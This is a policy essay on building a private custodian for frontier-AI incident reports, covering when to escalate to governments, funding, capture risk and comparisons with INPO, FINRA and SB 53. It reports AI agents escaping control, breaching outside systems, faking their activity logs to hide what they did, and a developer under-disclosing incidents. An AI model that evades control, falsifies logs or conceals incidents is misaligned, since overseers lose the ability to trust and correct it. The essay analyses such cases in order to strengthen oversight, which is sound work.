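A discretionary rule lets the custodian's staff decide whether to alert the government. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, state officials may pass the incident reports they receive to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Discretion works well for events that nobody foresaw. But it also gives officials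 an opportunity to pressure the staff who decide, and makes it hard for developers to predict what will happen to their reports.

A mandatory rule requires staff to send an alert whenever an event meets the trigger, which makes alerts easier to predict and harder to influence. But a duty to forward everything was one of the features that led an American court to treat a child-protection charity as part of the government.

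A rule can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. One proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but would let them choose whether to report near misses.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

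That charity, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, receives and forwards reports in the largest mandatory reporting system run through a private body. When an American internet company learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service, federal law requires it to report to the center as soon as reasonably possible. The center works out where the suspect or child probably is and sends the report to police there. Companies must preserve the material for a year, and a large company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a repeat offense.

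US law punishes companies for reporting too little suspected child sexual exploitation, but not for reporting too much. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 36.2 million reports in 2023 and classed 63,892 of them, or about one in 570, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the center let companies combine related reports.

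Many reports are of little use to police. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed police, company staff and the center's employees for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). Officers said they struggled to tell which reports to investigate first, and companies often left out important details, which the law allows. Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest ranged from 5 to about 8 percent. In 2020 Irish police received 4,192 referrals from the center and confirmed abuse material in 852, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

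Even a small share of tens of millions of reports can lead police to many abused children. But mistaken reports also hurt people. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, *The New York Times* found.

The duty also applies only to what a company knows, and the law does not require companies to search. Apple sent 267 reports in 2023, while Google sent more than a million. The gap mostly reflects how much each company searches, though their services also differ. The same could happen in AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if an assessment can trigger a report and no rule sets a minimum standard.

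### A therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, and Moore's superior ordered that no further action be taken to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

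In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could include warning the victim or telling the police. Moore, the therapist in the case, had told the police, but his patient later killed Tatiana Tarasoff, and her parents sued. For an AI custodian, too, it may be better to warn the person in danger than the government.

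The judges disagreed about what should trigger the duty. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he doubted that the profession had reliable standards for predicting it. Justice Clark feared that the duty would discourage patients from confiding in therapists and lead to more violence. In 1985 California's legislature limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

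An AI custodian's staff would also be poor at predicting rare disasters, so their rule should depend on facts they already have. But it should not require an identifiable victim. If an agent has escaped and nobody knows where it will go next, there is no particular person to warn, and a government may be the only useful recipient.

Texas, by contrast, lets therapists tell the police or medical staff about a dangerous patient but does not require it. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used differences between state laws to test Clark's prediction, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5 percent. The estimate is surprisingly large, since few killers are in therapy beforehand, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. It is still a reason to require custodians to alert the government only in a narrow set of cases.

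### The deadlines that already bind developers

Developers have their own reporting duties, whatever a custodian does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York's RAISE Act sets a single deadline for reporting incidents, while deadlines in California and the European Union vary with the incident's severity. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

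| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |
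| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

SB 53 requires only that a report give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized findings each year.

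The 24-hour reporting duty in SB 53 applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, most of which require that someone has been hurt. If an AI agent were inside a hospital's network but had not yet injured anyone, SB 53 might not require the developer to tell the authorities, however urgent the danger.

#### Filing through a custodian

None of these duties names a private custodian as a recipient, so a developer can't satisfy any of them just by telling one. A custodian could still help a developer prepare and submit a report. The 2022 American law on cyberattacks is a good model because it lets a company file through a third party, including an information-sharing organization, but holds the company responsible if the report is late or missing.

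A custodian could also report to California itself, because SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. Officials must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public. The custodian would need its sources' consent or a clear rule for when to escalate, or developers would stop trusting it.

Custodians have one possible route to a larger role under SB 53. California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict, even if the reports don't go to the state. Federal guidance that named a custodian as the recipient might therefore qualify. Congress could also replace the state rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act bill, the version proposed in July 2026 would displace the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. The bill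 had no clause to restore those rules if a court struck down the federal ones.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three cover harm that has already happened: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

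In July, Arnold and Llerena considered each condition of the fourth definition. They couldn't tell whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they did. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because the breach caused little financial harm and no injuries.

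More evidence of deception emerged in August, when METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services had already told lawmakers that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Snow's office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The flood of child-abuse reports supports that caution. But a threshold that requires proof of catastrophic risk means a developer must establish the risk before it reports, when officials may need the report to establish the risk themselves.

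GovAI wants reporting rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where many escapes begin. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible, which neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could do at first. European rules are broader in some respects, but GovAI notes that they don't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons among developers. A custodian could share these lessons even if its members had already reported to the EU authorities.

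#### Plans in Australia and Britain

Australia may go further than California. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government ordered an inquiry, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) published as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. He promised a regulator, independent evaluation of models, rapid mandatory notification of incidents and significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

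None of this is binding yet. The review only recommends that officials consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents, and it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In July the government expected to introduce its AI legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. A duty to report misaligned behavior could cover Company A's near miss.

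Britain's plan is less specific. On November 30, in the statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international compact that would include disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact would be a set of principles, and so far it has no threshold or deadline for developers.

### How escalation discourages reports

A simple model shows how the chance of an alert affects a developer's decision to report. Suppose the developer gains v by reporting, for instance because the custodian helps it fix the problem. If the custodian escalates the report, which happens with probability q, the developer loses L through investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the event with probability d, and the developer loses L plus a penalty F for its silence. It reports if

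v − qL > −d(L + F),

which means that

**q < (v + d(L + F))/L.**

With v = 2, L = 20 and no chance of discovery (d = 0), the developer reports only if q is below 10%. If d = 0.3 and F = 10, that limit rises to 55%.

That higher figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that outsiders won't discover an event that the developer has reported in confidence. If they still might, and the developer would lose L at most once, the condition becomes

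q < (v + dF)/((1 − d)L).

The limit is then about 36%. In both versions, the developer reports for any q below 100% if the chance of discovery reaches 60%. A greater chance of discovery therefore makes a custodian's escalation rule much easier for developers to accept.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how large L could be. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, accusing the company of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

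The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. Orders to change its testing or surrender profits could cost it far more.

A lawyer for one of OpenAI's rivals could draw opposite lessons from the case. The incidents OpenAI admitted to gave the state material for a lawsuit, which is a reason to disclose less. But the state is also using the gap between 80 and 27 against OpenAI, so staying silent hurt the company too.

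For a near miss, F may be close to zero. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but only if the law required a report. When F is close to zero, the 10% limit applies again to a developer that expects nobody to notice.

The model also gives a reason to prefer a precise mandatory rule to a vague discretionary one. Suppose nobody outside will discover any of 100 near misses, and a custodian would alert the government to 15 of them if it received them all. If developers can't predict which 15, each report carries a 15% risk of an alert, and they send none. If they know from a written rule which 15 would trigger an alert, they can safely send the other 85. The custodian would still miss the worst 15, which developers would probably report only if they had a legal duty to do so and there was a real chance of discovery.

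### A rule for Company A's report

A workable rule could have two mandatory triggers, one for imminent danger and one for a dangerous failure that several developers share.

| Part | Imminent danger | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Specific facts suggest that an AI system may kill or seriously injure someone, or disable critical infrastructure, unless somebody acts | Two developers report the same failure, and it could plausibly lead to such harm |
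| Who decides | Either of two reviewers on duty | Both reviewers |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the report arrives | 10 days after the second report arrives |
| Recipient | Anyone known to be at risk, and an authority able to act | A named government office and all member developers |
| Content | What is happening and how to stop it; the developer's name only if the recipient needs it to act | The failure and how to prevent it, without names |
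| Notice to the source | By the time the alert goes out, unless notice would increase the danger or break the law | At least two days before |
| Later review | An outside expert checks every alert within 30 days | Same |

The outside expert should also check a random sample of the reports the custodian did not escalate, since otherwise nobody would notice dangers the custodian missed.

Separately, if a developer's agent entered someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the system's owner within 72 hours. If the developer didn't, the custodian would have to. All other disclosures to governments would need the source's consent or a valid legal order.

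Letting either reviewer send an urgent alert means the custodian misses fewer real dangers but sends more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 10% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless reports. If either can send an alert, the custodian misses 1% of real dangers and sends alerts about nearly 10% of harmless reports. If both must agree, it misses 19% of real dangers but sends alerts about only 0.25% of harmless reports. Reviewers with the same training would probably make some of the same mistakes, so one should come from outside AI, perhaps from hospital or power-grid security.

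The custodian would not report Company A's near miss to the government under this rule, because the company's engineers stopped the agent within hours and nothing suggests continuing danger. Company A would tell the server's owner, and the custodian would tell Company B to check its test setup.

The owner could still call the police, so warnings to owners also increase the chance that Company A loses L. If owners called the police 30% of the time, Company A would stay silent when d = 0, because 30% is above the 10% limit. It would report when d = 0.3 and F = 10, even under the stricter limit of 36%. Legislators could solve much of this problem by requiring every developer to warn owners, whether or not it belongs to the custodian, because reporting to the custodian would then add little extra risk.

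#### A false alarm

Suppose a developer's monitoring software reports on a Friday night that an agent is changing drug doses in a hospital's computers. The developer's engineers don't answer the phone. One reviewer thinks the hospital is real and warns the hospital and the police, saying that nobody has confirmed the report. The hospital switches to paper records for the night. On Saturday the engineers explain that the agent was in a simulation that used a real hospital's name.

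The alert was reasonable given what the reviewer knew, and a night of working on paper was tolerable. The custodian should send a correction at once and require members to keep someone on call who can identify their simulations. The police should have received only the information they needed to protect the hospital. If they later want the developer's logs, they should have to use their ordinary legal powers.

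#### A missed catastrophe

Suppose one developer reports that its agent obtained passwords for software that controls power stations. Its engineers canceled the passwords the same day, so the reviewers see no imminent danger. Three weeks later, another developer reports almost the same thing. A custodian required to judge each report separately would file both without alerting the government, and a third company's agent might then black out a city.

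The shared-failure trigger would require a warning within 10 days of the second report. The warning would help only if it came before the blackout, so the reviewers should be able to send it sooner. The trigger would also depend on a reviewer recognizing that the two reports described the same failure.

If the second developer never reported, the trigger would not apply. The custodian could ask the first developer for consent to warn power companies without naming it, and most developers would probably agree. But when a failure involves critical infrastructure, a single report should be enough to require an anonymous warning. The developer would lose little, and the power companies would have three more weeks to change their passwords.

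## Who pays, who governs, and capture by members

A reviewer who warns the government about a developer's agent may be reporting a company that helps pay her salary. A body is captured when it serves those it is meant to check, or those who fund it, instead of its purpose. This can happen without a bribe or an order. For example, if the largest member complains about one warning, the staff may word the next one more gently.

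### Five sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it off | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member dues | Any member, by leaving | Gentle treatment of members, especially the largest | FS-ISAC, the banks' sharing center |
| Levy set by law | The legislature | Lobbying and political pressure over the budget | The US board that oversees company auditors |
| Government grant or contract | The agency or a new administration | Sudden cuts, informal requests for data | CHIRP's aviation program |
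| Philanthropy | The donors | Changing interests, or shares in AI companies | METR |
| Insurers' money | The insurers | Use of reports to raise premiums or refuse claims | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars |

Dues give the companies being monitored the most direct way to threaten a custodian, which is to withdraw their funding. Suppose six developers share a custodian's $12 million annual budget equally. If one leaves after a damaging alert, the custodian loses $2 million. If two others follow, it loses half its income. Dues based on revenue would be fairer to small members but would give the largest member even more leverage.

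Companies can't avoid a compulsory levy by leaving the body it funds. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on the listed companies, so an accounting firm that dislikes an inspection can't reduce the board's income. But Congress can still abolish the board, and in 2025 the House passed a bill that would have done so, although the provision was dropped in the Senate. An AI levy would fall on the companies under scrutiny, which would have good reason to lobby against it.

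Philanthropy suits a new custodian because a donor can act before a legislature does. However, some AI safety funding comes from people and foundations, such as the OpenAI Foundation, with large stakes in AI companies. A custodian that took such money would need to disclose it and keep the donor out of decisions about any company in which the donor has a stake.

Insurers lose money when accidents happen, so they have an interest in preventing them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can give a car a poor rating because insurers fund it, not carmakers. Insurer funding is more awkward for a body that collects incident reports, because an insurer that reads a developer's account of a mistake may raise that developer's premiums. An AI custodian could accept insurers' money but show them only general findings.

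Besides money, developers can withdraw the access to models and logs that an evaluator needs. Evaluators also need developers' staff to feel free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers has probably made that less likely. A custodian's analysts may also hope to work for a developer one day. Banning them from taking such jobs for a year after leaving would help, but it would make analysts harder to hire.

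### When the government stops paying

Two American cybersecurity programs learned in 2025 how quickly government money can disappear.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns state and local governments about cyberattacks. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money had kept membership free. In March 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut about $10 million a year from the nonprofit's funding, calling the work redundant. The nonprofit used its own money to cover part of the cut. CISA let the remaining agreement end on September 30, and MS-ISAC switched to paid membership. Small towns without security staff probably need the warnings most and are among the least able to pay.

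The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. On April 15, 2025, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the program, warned that its federal contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some CVE board members then announced a foundation that they hoped would end the program's dependence on a single government sponsor.

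As far as is publicly known, neither program had angered officials with a damaging report, so a custodian could lose a grant without doing anything controversial. One that did upset an administration would be in a worse position. MS-ISAC survived because it had a parent organization with other income and members it could charge, whereas a charity that served only AI employees would have neither.

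### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on how payment affects honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 of the plants to follow new rules:

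- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

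Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The old arrangement, in which the audited company chooses its auditor, corrupts audits because it can make lying profitable. Suppose an AI auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If an honest report would lose the client, it would cost the auditor $2 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, the false report costs only $1 million on average. When someone else assigns the work, an honest report loses no clients, so even a small chance of discovery makes lying unprofitable.

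The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgment about whether a model deceives its developers. A second AI evaluator could at least repeat some of the first one's tests and reread a sample of the same logs.

### Chemical plants inside and outside a voluntary program

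In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. The program had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. It used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 to compare about 3,600 plants, some owned by members and some by other companies. After accounting for differences in size and industry, it found that members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Companies with worse pollution records had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the program's reputation than for its advice.

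The study wasn't an experiment, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the data didn't capture. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used a different method and got an even worse result. Their *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program.

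These results should worry anyone designing a voluntary AI custodian. If membership reassures customers and regulators even when a developer reports nothing, the developers with the most to hide may be keen to join. The Frontier Model Forum has published no penalties for members that share nothing.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

An industry-funded body can be strong. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that December American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that operates a commercial reactor belongs to it, and members' dues fund it. The main account of how it works, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at any one plant could ruin all the others.

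Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies, who bring ideas back to their employers. It watches operators, inspects equipment and interviews managers. INPO then gives the company's chief executive a detailed report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which its president shows the chief executives how every plant has scored. An executive whose plant is near the bottom has to sit among colleagues who know that his failure could endanger their businesses. Several may offer help, and he can't easily dismiss them as people who don't understand reactors.

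A poor rating can also be expensive, because the companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership, and federal rules require reactor operators to carry property insurance, so leaving INPO would create a serious problem for a company's license as well as its reputation.

The last source of pressure is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which inspects plants itself and can close them. INPO has given it some safety reports on condition that they stay confidential, and an anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and wouldn't normally make them public. An industry body can therefore share information with a regulator without publishing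 it, but the public then has to trust both of them.

#### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. According to Rees, INPO's staff repeatedly took their concerns to senior executives at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, who promised improvements that didn't last. INPO kept the dispute within the industry.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric produced a recovery plan, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, thought it failed to address the main problem. In January 1988 he sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its management as well as its operators. The company's president and chairman left within months. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

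At Peach Bottom, INPO correctly identified bad management and eventually helped to remove it, even though the company paid its dues. But years of confidential criticism had failed, and during that time people living near the plant didn't know what INPO knew. Pate's letter arrived when the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Rees seems right to conclude that INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator behind it.

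The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 the typical number was zero. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

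#### Peer pressure among AI developers

Frontier developers depend to some extent on each other's safety, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. The escapes of summer 2026 have already led to investigations and proposed laws that affect the whole industry.

AI developers are also direct rivals. When INPO began, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by teaching its methods to another. An AI developer might welcome a rival's poor safety rating and use it to win customers. With only six companies taking part, criticism could also look like an attempt to slow down a competitor.

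AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's insurer, and no American regulator can shut down an unsafe AI developer's operations the way the NRC can shut down a nuclear plant. A custodian could copy INPO's visits and ratings quite easily, but without an insurer or regulator to back them, it would have little leverage over a company like Philadelphia Electric.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

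The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, began with a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and reviews its rules.

Thomas (2026) recounts how quickly the idea of a FINRA for AI spread. He proposed a federally supervised version in April, and Google adopted the FINRA structure in its policy framework in June. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version, with a board of independent technical experts. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's recommendations.

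#### The case for self-regulation

Supporters have serious reasons for wanting industry to pay. Hassabis argued that the body would need expensive experts and computing power. A government agency would struggle to match what developers pay those experts, and taxpayers may wonder why they should pay to make private products safe.

Speed is another reason. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. The Cato Institute suggests that independent technical organizations could update their tests regularly and focus on specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, without covering every model.

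Common rules could also help developers that want to be careful. Lawfare published an argument in April that AI risk is a collective action problem. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may skip tests that all of them would prefer to run. A body that sets common rules could solve this, but only if developers can't avoid the rules by not joining.

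#### The missing federal backstop

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but according to 李, the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

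The three companies continued without it. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out the body's enforcement powers. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

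Without federal oversight, the Standards Authority as now planned would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that leaves has to give up most of its business, whereas a developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. FINRA's members also can't just agree on weak rules, because the SEC reviews the rules. Much of the case that Thomas and the Cato Institute make for self-regulation relies on this kind of public supervision and so doesn't apply to the Standards Authority.

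Critics also worry about the companies outside it. 李 reports that the first round of assessments probably won't include Meta or many developers of open models, although the authority's standards could later cover them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the rules could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who might have little part in writing them. A $5 million test is a minor expense for Google but might be unaffordable for a small company. But exempting everyone else would leave out models that could be just as dangerous.

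#### Choosing the leaders

The companies' working group has discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its list of possible scientific advisers includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group reportedly hadn't formally approached everyone on the list.

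Well-known outsiders would give the authority credibility, and Barnes and Christiano have the technical knowledge it needs. They would also bring conflicts of interest. The authority plans to accredit auditors, and METR might want accreditation. Christiano would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

How the authority appoints and removes its leaders matters more than who they are. Suppose its board has 11 seats, of which companies fill five and outsiders fill six. If one outsider misses a meeting, the companies can block any proposal with a tie. If the companies can also refuse to renew an outsider's term, the outsiders may have little real control despite their majority. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but the SEC also reviews the board's actions.

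### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The accord's main promises are that each company would adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to study the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

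Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the job of following up on it went to the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

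| Date | Promise |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, companies that had resisted a new regulator have now accepted outside audits and public deadlines. The controls also address the right problem, since they are meant to prevent what Company A's agent did. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

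The weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, argues that rules for the audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has a business interest in such rules, but the results from Gujarat support his argument.

The signatories could fix much of this without a new law. They could pay equal amounts into a common fund and let a third party assign qualified auditors at random, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. Another auditor could then repeat a fifth of the tests. A developer should be able to object to an auditor who works for a competitor, but each objection should require a published reason. Because there are few qualified auditors, the same ones would return often, so the draw would have to be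 repeated every year or two.

None of the December promises requires an auditor to report its findings outside the company. If Company A's auditor discovered the escaped agent in the logs, the board committee might hear about it while Company B and the server's owner did not. The audit contract could require the auditor to report such cases to a custodian.

#### Government pressure behind the accord

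The task force can pressure companies that ignore the accord, for instance with the export controls Emil Michael has threatened. But pressure that depends on an official's discretion is less predictable than a regulator's published rules, and officials could use it for purposes other than safety.

Government oversight can lose its independence too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A custodian that relied on a single agency's backing would be exposed to the same political pressure.

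The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations to verify safety. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the industry's SAFE exchange), would place government evaluators inside companies. Congress has passed none of them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would supply the federal backstop that the Standards Authority lacks, but lawmakers would need to prevent developers from choosing whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy.

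### The cost of leaving

A company's dues give it power over a custodian mainly when leaving is cheap.

| Body | Who pays | What a company loses by leaving | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Members | Its insurance, and possibly its license | NRC |
| FINRA | Members | The right to deal with most investors | SEC |
| Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | Members | Membership of the trade association | None supervising the program |
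| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably members | Some reputation | None planned |
| White House accord | Each company pays its own auditor | Some reputation and official goodwill | A task force without a clear enforcement power |

Until a law deters members from leaving, an AI custodian could delay the loss of funding from departures by requiring members to pay three years of dues in advance. In the earlier example, six members would deposit $36 million, and a member that left in anger after six months would get no refund. A reserve of another $6 million would cover one member's missing dues for a further three years. The custodian would be most vulnerable when commitments came up for renewal, so members' terms should end in different years.

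Large customers could give developers another reason to stay. If hospitals, banks and government departments bought AI models only from members in good standing, a developer that left would lose business, much as a reactor operator that left INPO would lose its insurance. The custodian would then need a fair way to decide who was in good standing, and a developer should be able to lose that status for hiding an escape but never for reporting one.

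## Whether the custodian becomes an unaccountable power

If hospitals and banks bought AI models only from a custodian's members in good standing, expulsion could cost a developer much of its business. The people who run the custodian could misuse the power to expel even if no company or donor had captured them. They might want to protect the organization's reputation, or be too sure of their own judgment.

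### Four powers

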